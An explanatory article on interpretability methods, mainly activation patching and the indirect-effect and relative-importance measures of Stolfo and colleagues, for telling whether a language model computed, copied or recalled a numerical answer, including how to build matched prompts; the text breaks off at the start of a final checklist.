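# How to tell whether a language model computed, copied or recalled a number

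## What is the difference between computing, copying and recalling a number?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Suppose someone asks a model three questions: "What is 3 plus 4?", "Paul has 7 pears and 2 apples. How many pears does Paul have?" and "How many days are in a week?" The right answer is 7 each time. A person would calculate the first answer, find the second in the question, and remember the third. Whether a model also handles the three questions differently internally has to be tested, because a 7 looks the same however the model arrived at it.

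The three routes differ in where the information for the answer is. In arithmetic computation, the prompt (the text the model receives) contains the operands, such as 3 and 4. The result is neither in the prompt nor in the model's memory as a fact, so the model has to combine the operands. In number retrieval, or copying, the result is already in the prompt and the model has to select it, for example by choosing 7 rather than 2 because the question is about pears. In factual recall, the model uses its weights, the numerical settings (often billions of them) that are fixed by training and stay the same from one prompt to the next. For example, "How many days are in a week?" doesn't contain a 7, so the model has to get it from its weights.

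Copying and recall are fairly easy to distinguish. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) also separates them by whether the model uses information in the prompt or knowledge in its weights. Computation is harder to distinguish from recall because a model that adds also relies on its weights, since nothing in the prompt explains how to add. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), a study of how models fetch information from the prompt, accordingly groups "What is 47 + 23?" with "Which country does Paris belong to?" as tasks that need no such fetching. The weights hold the answer about Paris, but they may hold only a method for working out the sum. They may also hold the answer to a sum like "3 plus 4", which is common enough in ordinary text that a model could have stored it like any other fact. A prompt therefore defines the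 task but doesn't show how the model gets the answer.

The output can show which route a model took when different routes lead to different answers. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) creates this conflict by putting a wrong capital for a country in the prompt. An answer counts as memorized if the model favours the true capital and as in-context if it favours the wrong one. The three questions above create no such conflict. More generally, two models with identical behaviour may carry out radically different computations, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models.

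### Why the route matters

The difference matters in practice when a model meets new numbers. Remembered sums don't include the answer for a new pair of operands, whereas a procedure for adding may still work. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) approaches this through a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke, about someone who has never added numbers of 57 or more. Everything this person has done with the word "plus" fits both addition and an operation called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Only a new case such as 68 plus 57 separates the two, because addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. The paper reports a similar break in language models, whose accuracy on addition was close to perfect for numbers no longer than those in training but collapsed for longer ones.

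A model can carry out a real calculation with a mechanism that works only up to a certain number of digits, so those models may not have merely memorized their sums. Knowing whether a model computed, copied or recalled a number helps to predict where it will fail, but a model that computes can still fail on some operands.

Knowing whether a number was computed, copied or recalled also helps an engineer find the source of an error. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer (chain of thought), and they can then either calculate the final number in a last step or copy it from the reasoning. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) tested three small models, with one to three billion weights, on school-level word problems. Over 500 problems, the final answer matched the last number in the written reasoning 96 to 97% of the time, and more than 90% of the time even when the answer was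 wrong. Liu then altered the reasoning on problems that the models had originally solved. When every intermediate step was correct but the last number was wrong, one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered 8% of the problems correctly. When Liu instead cut the text off before the final number, the same model answered 40% correctly. So it could finish a fair share of the calculations, but copied anyway when there was a number to copy. For such a model, an engineer would need to fix whatever put the wrong number into the written reasoning, since the last step only copied it. Models with seven to eight billion weights copied more selectively, so the result should not be extended to large models without further tests.

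Claims that a model "really reasons" or "only remembers" depend on the same distinction. Liu warns that tests of written reasoning can mistake copying an answer for calculating it. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic, shows the model examples of the new rule, and counts how often the model still gives the ordinary answer. Less capable models kept falling back on ordinary arithmetic even after many examples. *MatheMagic* reasonably treats this as reliance on memorized knowledge, but a model could produce the ordinary sum either by recalling a stored answer or by calculating with the ordinary rule. Distinguishing the two requires examining the model's internals, because both produce the same answer.

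### The parts of a transformer

Current chat assistants use an architecture called the transformer. Research on numbers mostly concerns its decoder-only form, in which each point in a text can draw on what came before it but not on what follows. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or whole numbers, and each token occupies a position. Models split numbers differently. The main experiments in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) use GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. GPT-J represents each number up to 300 as a single token, so it gives the whole answer in one prediction. LLaMA, another model in the study, uses a separate token for every digit.

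The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in GPT-J), and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularized a useful way of seeing what happens next. At every position there is a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it without replacing it. What a layer has added stays there unless a later layer actively removes it. A layer consists of an attention block and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block), and for a single position its effect is

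hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

In words: the residual stream after layer l equals the residual stream before that layer, plus the output of the attention block, plus the output of the MLP. In the standard design the MLP takes its input after attention has made its addition. In GPT-J both blocks start from the same hₗ₋₁ and work in parallel. The sum has the same form in either case. (It leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalization, which matters little for the argument.) Applying the equation to all n layers in turn gives

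hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

where h₀ is the vector for the token at the start. The final vector is thus a sum of separate contributions, and a researcher can ask of each one what difference it makes. The contributions are not independent of each other, however. A change to an early one alters the input of everything after it.

Attention and MLPs do different things to the stream. An attention block contains several heads that operate side by side. For each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and to every earlier one, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from them, and adds the result to the stream at the position where it is working. With a high weight on "7" and low weights elsewhere, it brings across mostly information about the 7. An MLP takes the vector h at one position and nothing else. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear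 function σ to the outcome and multiplies by a second matrix:

m = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The model repeats this at every position with the same weights. *Sightline* (2026) concludes that attention is the only operation that moves information from one position to another. The exception is hybrid models that replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also move information between positions.

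After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The answer to "What is 3 plus 4?" therefore depends on the residual stream at the end of the prompt, but the 3 and the 4 appear earlier. Attention has to move information about them forward, in one or more steps. Because an MLP has access to only one position at a time, it can help combine 3 with 4 only at a position that already contains information about both.

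### Observing and intervening

A model's activations are the values that run through these components on a particular prompt. The most direct way to study them is with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the activations. If a probe can predict the sum 7 from the residual stream at the last token, the activations there contain information about the sum, but the model may not have computed it there. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, points out that the probe's success also doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

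*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows that a network can compute a subtotal without using it to produce its output. Its example is a network small enough to check by hand, which takes three numbers i, j and k and outputs their sum. Three intermediate units hold i + j, i + j + k and k, and the output comes only from the i + j + k unit. On the input 1, 2, 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the i + j unit would score perfectly, so an observer might infer that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third to that subtotal. We can test this by replacing the 3 in the i + j unit with 9, its value on the input 4, 5, 6. If the network used the subtotal, it would now output 9 + 3 = 12, but it still outputs 6.

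Probes can also mislead in both directions in real language models. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, took word problems and made ten copies of each that differed only in the last digit of one number. A probe that used the differences between the copies could recover that digit at the last token of the prompt with an average accuracy of 79 to 88% in three models and 92 to 97% in a fourth. Guessing would give 10%. A standard probe, which sees one prompt at a time, reached only 12 to 27%, so a probe can fail even when the information is present. In one of the models, a number in an added, irrelevant sentence could also be read at the last token, and so could a colour word. A probe that appears to have found a computed result may therefore be detecting traces of the inputs that determine it.

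Shalev Merin also tested questions of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The model has to get from the city to the country but never writes the country down. From the twelfth layer on, a probe could identify the country at the last token with at least 92% accuracy. Replacing the model's whole state at that token did not change the answer, but a replacement at an earlier token did. So the model used the country at the earlier token, and the country was still present at the last token but no longer used.

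To intervene on a model, a researcher changes one activation, lets the rest of the model run, and checks whether the answer changes. Neural networks suit this kind of experiment unusually well because, as Geiger and colleagues remark, they are closed systems in which every value can be inspected and changed. The most common intervention for comparing tasks is activation patching, which replaces an activation with the value it had on a different prompt. But Barez and colleagues stress that interventions can show that one pathway contributes to an answer and still miss others that also contribute.

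### What each route would predict

For each of the three routes, we can predict what an intervention should find. To compute an arithmetic result, the model has to use attention to bring information about the operands and the operator ("plus") to a common position, most simply the last token, and then turn that information into a result there. MLPs are the natural candidates for this second step because they can transform the information at a position nonlinearly. Stolfo and colleagues proposed this hypothesis. If it is right, patching the MLPs at the last token with their values from another sum should shift the model's output towards that sum's answer.

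Copying needs much less from those MLPs. Attention has to identify which number belongs to the pears and move it to the end of the prompt. That number is already the answer, so some MLPs may still help turn it into a prediction, but they don't have to calculate it.

Recall should also depend on MLPs, since Barez and colleagues say that MLPs often retrieve factual knowledge. It would then differ from computation in where it happens. The model can look up a fact about weeks as soon as it has processed the word "week", in early layers and well before the end of the prompt, and attention can then carry the 7 forward. To add two numbers, the model must first bring information about both together.

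All of this could turn out wrong, because the idea that attention moves information and MLPs transform it is only a rough generalization. An attention head multiplies whatever it moves by matrices, so in principle it could turn "week" into "7" on the way. And a model that has stored "3 plus 4" as a fact might recall the answer much as it recalls the number of days in a week. The most informative comparison is between adding and copying, because the model outputs a number in both. If the MLPs at the last token mattered equally in the two tasks, they would probably be helping to produce numbers of any origin. A much larger effect for adding would be evidence that they help calculate the sum. Stolfo and colleagues ran this comparison in 2023, with factual questions as a third case.

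## How is the effect of one component measured?

To find out whether adding and copying depend on different components, a researcher needs a number for how much each component contributes to an answer. Stolfo and colleagues get this number by activation patching. They take two prompts that differ only in their operands, such as "What is 3 plus 4?" (prompt 1) and "What is 8 plus 5?" (prompt 2). They write r for the answer to prompt 1, here 7, and r′ for the answer to prompt 2, here 13. To measure one component, for example the MLP in layer 19 at the last token, they proceed as follows:

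1. Run the model on prompt 1 and store the component's output.
2. Run the model on prompt 2 and note P(r) and P(r′), the probabilities that it gives to 7 and to 13.
3. Run prompt 2 again, but overwrite the component's output with the stored value from prompt 1. The model calculates everything after that point as usual.
4. Note the new probabilities, P\*(r) and P\*(r′), and compare them with the old ones.

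Prompt 2 still contains the sum 8 plus 5. If the overwriting nevertheless moves probability from 13 to 7, the component's output contains information that affects which of the two answers the model gives. If nothing changes, that information takes another path through the model. The researchers repeat this for every layer and token position and average over many pairs of prompts. For GPT-J, one full sweep over the MLPs took about 15 hours on a single graphics processor.

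### Where the method comes from

The method builds on Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), which divides the effect of a cause into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that doesn't. Suppose a training course raises wages partly because it gives people a certificate. The indirect effect is the change in wages if people had not taken the course but held the certificate anyway. Nobody can observe this for a real person, who either took the course or didn't, but researchers can measure it in a neural network by running the network again with the same input and a changed mediator.

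*Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig et al., 2020) applied mediation analysis to language models, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau et al., 2022) used it to study factual recall. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (Modica, Landin et al., 2026) summarizes the 2022 version, which runs the model three times on the same factual prompt. In the first run, the model completes the prompt normally. In the second, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually stops the model from giving the right answer. In the third, the researcher keeps the noise but restores one component to its value from the first run. The component's indirect effect is the probability of the right answer in the third run minus its probability in the second.

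Stolfo and colleagues use a second ordinary prompt instead of noise. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that this choice can change the result. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the MLPs that was two to five times as high as the peak with replaced words. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacing the operands gave a concentration up to four times as sharp as noise did. Multiplication showed almost no difference. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into internal states that did not occur in training, so that its mechanisms partly break down. A study that used noise for facts and replacement for sums would therefore find a difference between recall and computation that came partly from the method. Stolfo and colleagues avoid this problem by using ordinary prompts for all three tasks.

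### The indirect effect

Their formula for the indirect effect takes both answers into account:

IE = ½ [ (P\*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P\*(r′)) / P\*(r′) ]

It becomes easier to read if we carry out the two divisions. The first term is P\*(r)/P(r) − 1 and the second is P(r′)/P\*(r′) − 1, so

IE + 1 = ½ [ P\*(r)/P(r) + P(r′)/P\*(r′) ]

IE + 1 is thus the average of two ratios, the factor by which the patch multiplies the probability of 7 and the factor by which it divides the probability of 13. A patch that changes nothing gives two ratios of 1 and an IE of 0. Suppose a patch raises the probability of 7 from 0.02 to 0.30 and lowers that of 13 from 0.60 to 0.20. The ratios are 0.30/0.02 = 15 and 0.60/0.20 = 3, which average 9, so the IE is 8.

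*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes between testing whether an activation is sufficient to restore an answer and whether it is necessary to maintain one. The ratio for 7 is closer to a test of sufficiency, because it measures how far the inserted value brings about the answer to prompt 1. The ratio for 13 is closer to a test of necessity, because it measures how much the model loses when the original value is removed.

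The difference matters particularly for sums. If a patch exchanged only the information about the first operand, the model would have a 3 from prompt 1 and a 5 from prompt 2, and might well answer 8. The probability of 13 would fall sharply, but 7 would be no more likely than before. The IE would still be high, so a high IE at an operand's position doesn't mean that this position alone can produce the other prompt's answer.

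### Relative importance

We cannot compare IEs directly between tasks, because the largest possible IE depends on the probabilities before the patch. No probability can exceed 1, so P\*(r)/P(r) is at most 1/P(r). The ratio can reach 50 if the model gives the other prompt's answer a probability of 0.02 before the patch, and 10,000 if that probability is 0.0001. Two tasks can therefore have very different IEs even when patching works equally well in both.

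Stolfo and colleagues therefore ask what share of the total effect belongs to a chosen group of MLPs. They call this share the relative importance:

RI = (sum of log(IE + 1) over the chosen MLPs) / (sum of log(IE + 1) over all MLPs)

"All MLPs" includes the MLP in every layer at every token position. The logarithm keeps a single very large IE from dominating the total. For example, if a toy model had only three MLPs, with IEs of 8, 2 and 0, the logarithms of IE + 1 would be 2.20, 1.10 and 0. The first MLP would then have a relative importance of 2.20/3.30, or 67%, compared with 80% using the raw IEs.

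The late last-token MLPs are the group that matters for comparing computation, copying and recall. Stolfo and colleagues define them as the MLPs from the middle layer to the last one, at the final token of the prompt. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, these are layers 14 to 28.

A share also depends on the other effects in the total. Tokens before the first difference between the two prompts have identical activations in both, so patching them has no effect. Every token from the first difference onwards can add to the total. Suppose the late last-token MLPs contribute 6 and all other MLPs contribute 9, which gives the late last-token MLPs a relative importance of 40%. Ten more tokens after the first difference, each contributing 0.6, would raise the total from 15 to 21 and lower the share to 29%, even though the late last-token MLPs still contributed 6. The number of words that differ between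 the prompts also matters, because the first-layer MLP at each of them tends to have a large effect.

A longer prompt may therefore be one reason the share is lower for copying. Stolfo and colleagues report that the share in GPT-J is 40% for arithmetic and under 9% for copying. For prompt length to explain that whole difference, the effects outside the late last-token MLPs in the example would have to grow sevenfold. Still, prompt length could explain part of the difference, so we can't attribute all of it to mechanism.

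*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) compares tasks by ranking the connections between a model's components, instead of using a share. Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, and measured how much disrupting each of Gemma-2-2B's more than 79,000 connections worsens performance on each subtask. Sun then ranked the connections by importance for each subtask and calculated how well each pair of rankings agrees. A longer prompt adds no connections to the list, and the overall size of the effects doesn't change the ranking. But because ranks leave out the size of the effects, two tasks could have the same ranking even if one depended far more on its most important connections.

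### Small probabilities and broken outputs

Zhang and Nanda applied the formula for the IE to sums in GPT-J and found the same pattern as Stolfo and colleagues, with an extremely pronounced peak. They found that the peak was so pronounced because the model usually gives the other sum's answer a tiny probability before the patch. Dividing by this tiny number makes the first term of the formula very large, so it typically dominated the second.

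Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities, and the difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that this is a natural unit because the logits depend almost linearly on the residual stream, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

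Current studies often also divide the measured change by the largest change one could expect. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026), a study of how models follow if-then rules, measures how far a patch moves the logit difference from its value on the patched prompt towards its value on the other prompt. The result is 0 if the logit difference doesn't move and 1 if it reaches its value on the other prompt. The table compares these measures on three invented patches. The last column is calculated on the assumption that the probabilities of r and r′ are swapped on prompt 1.

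| Patch | P(r) | P(r′) | IE | log(IE + 1) | Change in logit difference | Fraction of possible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 0.02 → 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.20 | 8 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 0.56 |
| Tiny starting probability | 0.0001 → 0.01 | 0.60 → 0.59 | 49.5 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 0.27 |
| Damaged output | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.60 → 0.01 | 29.5 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 0.60 |

The patch with the tiny starting probability leaves the model's answer unchanged, but its IE is six times that of the worked example. Taking the logarithm reduces this ratio to less than two, so tiny starting probabilities distort relative importance much less than they distort the IE. This holds only if researchers take the logarithm before averaging over prompt pairs. If they average the IEs first, a few pairs with tiny starting probabilities can dominate the result. The published definition of relative importance doesn't specify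 the order.

In the damaged output, the patch lowers the probability of r′ without making r any more likely, and the model now puts 97% of its probability on other tokens. All four measures still rate this patch above the one in the worked example. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of such false positives and advise looking at the two answers separately. Thavarasa and Sukumar also count how often a patch flips the answer, but they accept a flip only if the two possible answers together keep a probability of at least 0.30. The damaged output, with 0.03, would fail that test. Stolfo and colleagues have no such threshold in their formula, but they did check how often a patch changed the model's actual prediction. The layers where patching most often produced the desired answer were also those with the highest IE.

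The IE is also poor at detecting components that work against an answer, because it can't fall below −1 but can rise into the thousands. Zhang and Nanda noticed a similar weakness in plain probabilities. In a task about names, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 before patching, so a harmful attention head could lower it by at most 0.03. Measuring probability therefore revealed only one of two heads known to be harmful, while measuring the logit difference revealed both.

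### When both prompts have the same answer

Stolfo and colleagues also patch between sums with different operands and the same result, such as 25 plus 7 and 14 plus 18. This fixed-result control is meant to separate information about the operands from information about the result. But when r and r′ are the same number, the formula behaves differently. With P for the probability of that number before the patch and P\* for its probability afterwards, the formula becomes

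IE = ½ [ (P\* − P)/P + (P − P\*)/P\* ] = (P\* − P)² / (2 P P\*)

The change in probability is now squared, which makes small effects much smaller relative to large ones. If one patch lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.30, its IE is 0.25. If another lowers it from 0.60 to 0.54, its IE is about 0.0056. The first IE is 45 times as large as the second, and the ratio is still 40 after taking log(IE + 1). The change in log probability is less than seven times as large for the first patch as for the second.

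A share calculated this way gives extra weight to the components with the largest effects, which in this control include the first MLPs at the operand tokens. The paper's main text has no separate formula for the control. If Stolfo and colleagues applied the printed formula unchanged, part of the drop they report in the share of the late last-token MLPs could come from the squaring.

An appendix repeats some of the measurements with log probabilities. It adds the increase in log P(r) to the decrease in log P(r′), which equals the change in the logit difference. When the two answers are the same, it uses the absolute change in log probability, without squaring it. The effects again appeared in the first-layer MLPs at the operands and in the attention blocks and MLPs at the last token. This is good evidence that the location of the peaks doesn't depend on the original formula. But the check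 covers only two-operand sums in GPT-J, and the appendix doesn't report relative importance, so it doesn't show how large the shares would be with log probabilities or how much they would differ between computing, copying and recalling.

### Patching compared with removal and editing

Ablation is simpler than patching. The researcher sets a component's output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and checks what the model can no longer do. But one output can contain several kinds of information, and ablation disturbs all of them at once. For example, an MLP at the last token might help to encode that the text is English, that the answer should be a number, and which number it should be. If ablating the MLP ruins both addition and copying, it may just be needed for giving numbers of any kind. Patching from one sum to another changes only what differs between the two prompts, which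 is the main reason Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it over ablation in most situations.

For the same reason, patching misses components that do the same thing in both prompts. Both "3 plus 4" and "8 plus 5" contain "plus", so patching a component that carried only information about the operator would have no effect. Stolfo and colleagues tested for such components separately, using prompts with the same operands and different operators.

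Ablation can also understate a component's effect, because removing the component changes the input of later ones, which can then compensate. Researchers have found backup attention heads that contribute little in normal operation but become active when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study of this "Hydra effect" by McGrath and colleagues, in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. If a head normally adds 10 to the logit of the right answer, removing it might then lower the logit by only 3. A small ablation effect can therefore mean either that a component is unimportant or that it has a good substitute. If substitutes are more common in one task than in another, ablation will make the tasks look more different than they are.

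Patching one component at a time can understate its importance. If two MLPs both supply the result, overwriting one leaves the other still pushing the output towards 13, so each looks less important than the pair. Zhang and Nanda compared patching several neighbouring MLPs together with patching them one at a time and adding up the effects. On factual prompts, patching them together usually gave a peak effect at least 20% higher. Relative importance adds up single effects, so it misses any effect that MLPs produce only in combination.

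A component can have a large effect without having done the calculation. A late MLP's output on prompt 1 depends on everything the model worked out earlier, so the MLP may have computed the 7, or it may have amplified a 7 that an earlier component computed. To distinguish these cases, researchers can use path patching, which sends the overwritten value to only one chosen later component. The other components still receive the original value.

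In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a component with a large effect is also the right place to change the model permanently. They used 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they used the noise method of Meng and colleagues to measure which MLP layers carried the information. They then changed the weights of a single MLP to replace the fact with a false one, and repeated this at several layers. They scored each edit by the increase in the probability of the false answer, as a fraction of the largest increase possible.

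Hase and colleagues found that where a fact appeared to be located predicted almost nothing about where editing it would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the measured effect for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, success was slightly lower for facts with a larger effect there. The edits worked well at nearly every layer except the last. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so, which would allow an edit in one layer to override information from others.

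They don't conclude that the measurements of location are wrong. Patching shows which activations carry information while the model answers, and editing shows which weights can be changed to alter the answer. Their experiments only cover facts, so sums may behave differently. But an engineer who finds that certain MLPs matter most when a model adds would still have to test whether changing those MLPs is the best way to correct its sums.

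## How should the tasks be built so that only the route to the answer differs?

Patching may show that the late last-token MLPs matter more for a sum than for a copying question, but any difference between the prompts could be the reason. If the sums were about fruit and the copying questions about capital cities, for example, the topic might explain the result. Ideally, the prompts would match in everything except how the model gets from them to the answer. Some differences always remain, though, and we need to know whether each could increase or decrease the measured effect.

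### The prompts and their controls

For arithmetic, Stolfo and colleagues used six templates for each of the four basic operations. The templates for addition include "How much is n₁ plus n₂?", "The sum of n₁ and n₂ is" and "n₁ + n₂ =". They drew 50 pairs of prompts for each template and operation, 1,200 in total. Operands and results are whole numbers from 1 to 300, so each is a single token for GPT-J. Each question follows two solved examples of the same operation, which help the model answer correctly.

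The copying task uses the template "Paul has n₁ e₁ and n₂ e₂. How many e_q does Paul have?" The things e₁ and e₂ are chosen at random, from categories such as animals, fruits or office tools, and e_q is one of the two. The prompts in a pair differ only in e_q. For example, "How many pears does Paul have?" becomes "How many apples does Paul have?", while the first sentence remains "Paul has 7 pears and 2 apples."

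The factual prompts come from LAMA, a benchmark that turns entries in a knowledge base into sentences for a model to complete. Stolfo and colleagues chose six of its relations: the capital of a country, the country that a city is the capital of, a person's place of birth, place of death and native language, and the class that something belongs to. For each relation they drew 100 pairs of subjects. Swapping one subject for the other might change "Paris is the capital of" to "Rome is the capital of".

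They also ran three controls on the sums. In the fixed-result control, a component that carries information about the operands should still have an effect, but a component that carries only the result should lose most of its effect. Another control keeps the operands and changes the operation to show where the model handles information about the operation. For instance, it asks for the product of 11 and 7 instead of their sum.

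The remaining control replaces digits with words, such as "2" with "two", to test whether the findings depend on how the prompt represents numbers. GPT-J's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, breaks the words for larger numbers into several tokens, so this version covers only "one" to "twenty". The control therefore changes the range of numbers as well as the notation. GPT-J's accuracy rises from 67.8% to 81.3%, which Stolfo and colleagues attribute to the smaller set of possible answers. When they later compared single neurons, they also limited the digit version and the copying task to numbers from 1 to 20, so the range no longer differed.

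The published controls cover only arithmetic, but a control for copying that keeps the answer fixed would be easy to build. If the prompt says Paul has 7 pears and 7 apples, asking about apples instead of pears changes which 7 the model should copy, but the answer is still 7.

### What else differs between the tasks

The table shows the main remaining differences, with the accuracies that Stolfo and colleagues report for GPT-J.

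| | Arithmetic | Copying | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of answer | Number | Number | Place, language or class |
| What changes within a pair | Both operands | The noun in the question | The subject |
| Example of the text from the first change onwards | "3 plus 4?" | "pears does Paul have?" | "Paris is the capital of" |
| Accuracy | 67.8% | 86.7% | 65.0% |

None of the factual answers is a number. A component that helps to produce any kind of number would therefore matter for the sums but not for the facts, and would make computing and recalling look more different than they are. Such components are plausible. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) compares a model's internal states when it is about to give the same number for different reasons, including in the task "Repeat this number: 43", which needs no arithmetic. By one measure, the states for repetition and arithmetic were about as similar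 (0.690) as the states for different arithmetic expressions (0.655). By another, arithmetic expressions were closer to each other (0.633) than to repetition (0.518). Much of what looks like the result of a calculation may therefore also be present when a model only repeats a number. The copying task controls for this because its answers are numbers too.

The copying task has a different problem, because changing "pears" to "apples" only changes which number the model should pick, whereas changing the operands changes the numbers in the prompt. Zhang and Nanda found that this kind of choice can greatly affect the result. They used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found three attention heads that copy the right name to the end. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with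 "Mary", which reverses the answer but leaves both names in the prompt, patching missed most of these heads. When they instead changed the two names at the start of the sentence, almost every version of patching found all three. They suggest that the first change traces which name the model should give, while the second traces the names themselves.

Changing the noun in Paul's story resembles the first of these changes, and changing the operands of a sum resembles the second. Part of the measured difference between adding and copying could therefore come from what the researchers changed, though it's hard to predict which way this would shift the result. Changing the number of pears in the story while keeping the question the same would fix this.

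Prompt length, by contrast, probably explains little of the lower share that the late last-token MLPs have in copying. The copying prompts contain a whole story, but everything before the noun in the question is identical within a pair and so adds nothing to the total effect. The text from the noun onwards is about as long as a sum, as the table shows.

The number of changed tokens matters more. A sum has two changed operands, and their first-layer MLPs add to the total, which lowers the share of the late last-token MLPs. This biases the result against the hypothesis that these late MLPs are especially important for arithmetic. In the factual prompts, a person's name can take up several tokens, which lowers the late MLPs' share for facts and so exaggerates the difference between computing and recalling.

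Names can also differ in their number of tokens. If one name has two tokens and the other has four, the words after them fall at different positions, and it becomes unclear which activation should replace which. Zhang and Nanda avoided this by collecting 145 pairs of factual prompts with equal numbers of tokens. Stolfo and colleagues matched subjects by relation, but don't mention matching them by length.

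Some of the arithmetic prompts may not require arithmetic. Operands can be as small as 1, so the answer to "What is 12 times 1?" is already in the prompt. There are 1,767 ordered pairs of whole numbers whose product is at most 300, and 599 of them contain a 1. If Stolfo and colleagues drew evenly from all permitted pairs, a model could answer about a third of the multiplications by copying an operand. Zhang and Nanda used factors from 1 to 23, which reduces that share to less than a tenth. Such problems would make the arithmetic task more like the copying task and hide part of a real difference between the two.

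GPT-J's accuracy also differs between the tasks. When it would have answered the first prompt incorrectly, patching its activations into the second prompt can't be expected to produce the first prompt's correct answer, so errors weaken the measured effects. This should affect arithmetic more than copying, because GPT-J answers about 68% of the arithmetic problems correctly (from 41% for division to 83% for multiplication), compared with 87% of the copying questions. Its accuracy on facts is 65%, but Stolfo and colleagues counted only the possible answers to the six relations as candidates. The model's first choice from its whole vocabulary may be right less often.

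The comparison between adding and copying is more trustworthy than the comparison with facts. Errors, changed operands and multiplication by 1 should all make the difference between adding and copying look smaller than it is, though what changes within a pair is still the main open problem. In the comparison with facts, the type of answer and the long names both make the difference look larger.

### Holding more constant

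Later studies match their prompts more closely. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) uses pairs of problems with the same numbers but different logic, for instance because a character eats some of the fruit, which turns addition into subtraction. It also uses pairs with the same logic but different numbers. Shalev Merin builds twin problems that differ only in the operation. If a probe reads a + b equally well from both twins, the state may just hold a mixture of the two numbers from which many combinations can be read. So only a signal that changes with the operation is good evidence of a calculation.

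*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compares word problems with versions that contain one more clause and need one more operation. The shorter version includes padding, and the analysis covers only the 3,763 cases in which the model answers both versions correctly. These three designs are good examples of how to match prompts, but they compare one calculation with another, and we also need prompts in which the model copies a number or recalls one as a fact.

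In *Birds have four legs?!*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2020) collected 1,131 statements of facts with numerical answers, such as "Ants have six legs" and "There are seven days in a week", and asked models to fill in the number. They also put 1,000 random words into the sentence "a [x] usually has [blank] legs". BERT-Large, a model from 2018, gave "four" an average probability of 39%, more than twice that of any other answer. Such a model may therefore be right about dogs without having recalled anything about them. Current models have learned far more of these facts, but the random-word test is still useful because a tendency to answer "four" would look like recall when four is the correct answer.

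### A matched set

We can combine these ideas in a single story: "The dog has 7 pears and 1 apple." The model can copy the answer to "How many pears does it have?" (7), calculate the answer to "How many fruits does it have?" (8) and recall the answer to "How many legs does it have?" (4). The three prompts differ in one word. "How many pieces of fruit does it have in total?" would be more natural but longer.

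The three answers are different, however. This is unavoidable for copying and adding, since the total is always larger than either of its parts. We therefore need a second comparison, in which the answers match and the stories differ slightly:

| Route | Prompt with the answer 8 | Changed to give the answer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | The dog has 7 pears and 1 apple. How many fruits does it have? | 7 becomes 5 |
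| Copying | The dog has 8 pears and 1 apple. How many pears does it have? | 8 becomes 6 |
| Recalling | The spider has 4 pears and 1 apple. How many legs does it have? | "spider" becomes "ant" |

Adding and copying now involve the same kind of change at the same position, with the same effect on the answer. If patching still shows that the late last-token MLPs matter much more for adding, the type of answer and the changed word can't explain the difference. A real dataset would need many such stories, with every number serving equally often as the answer on each route. We could also patch between the "pears" and "fruits" questions about the same story. This would be similar to changing the operation in a sum, because only the instruction changes.

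Before patching, a researcher should check the following:

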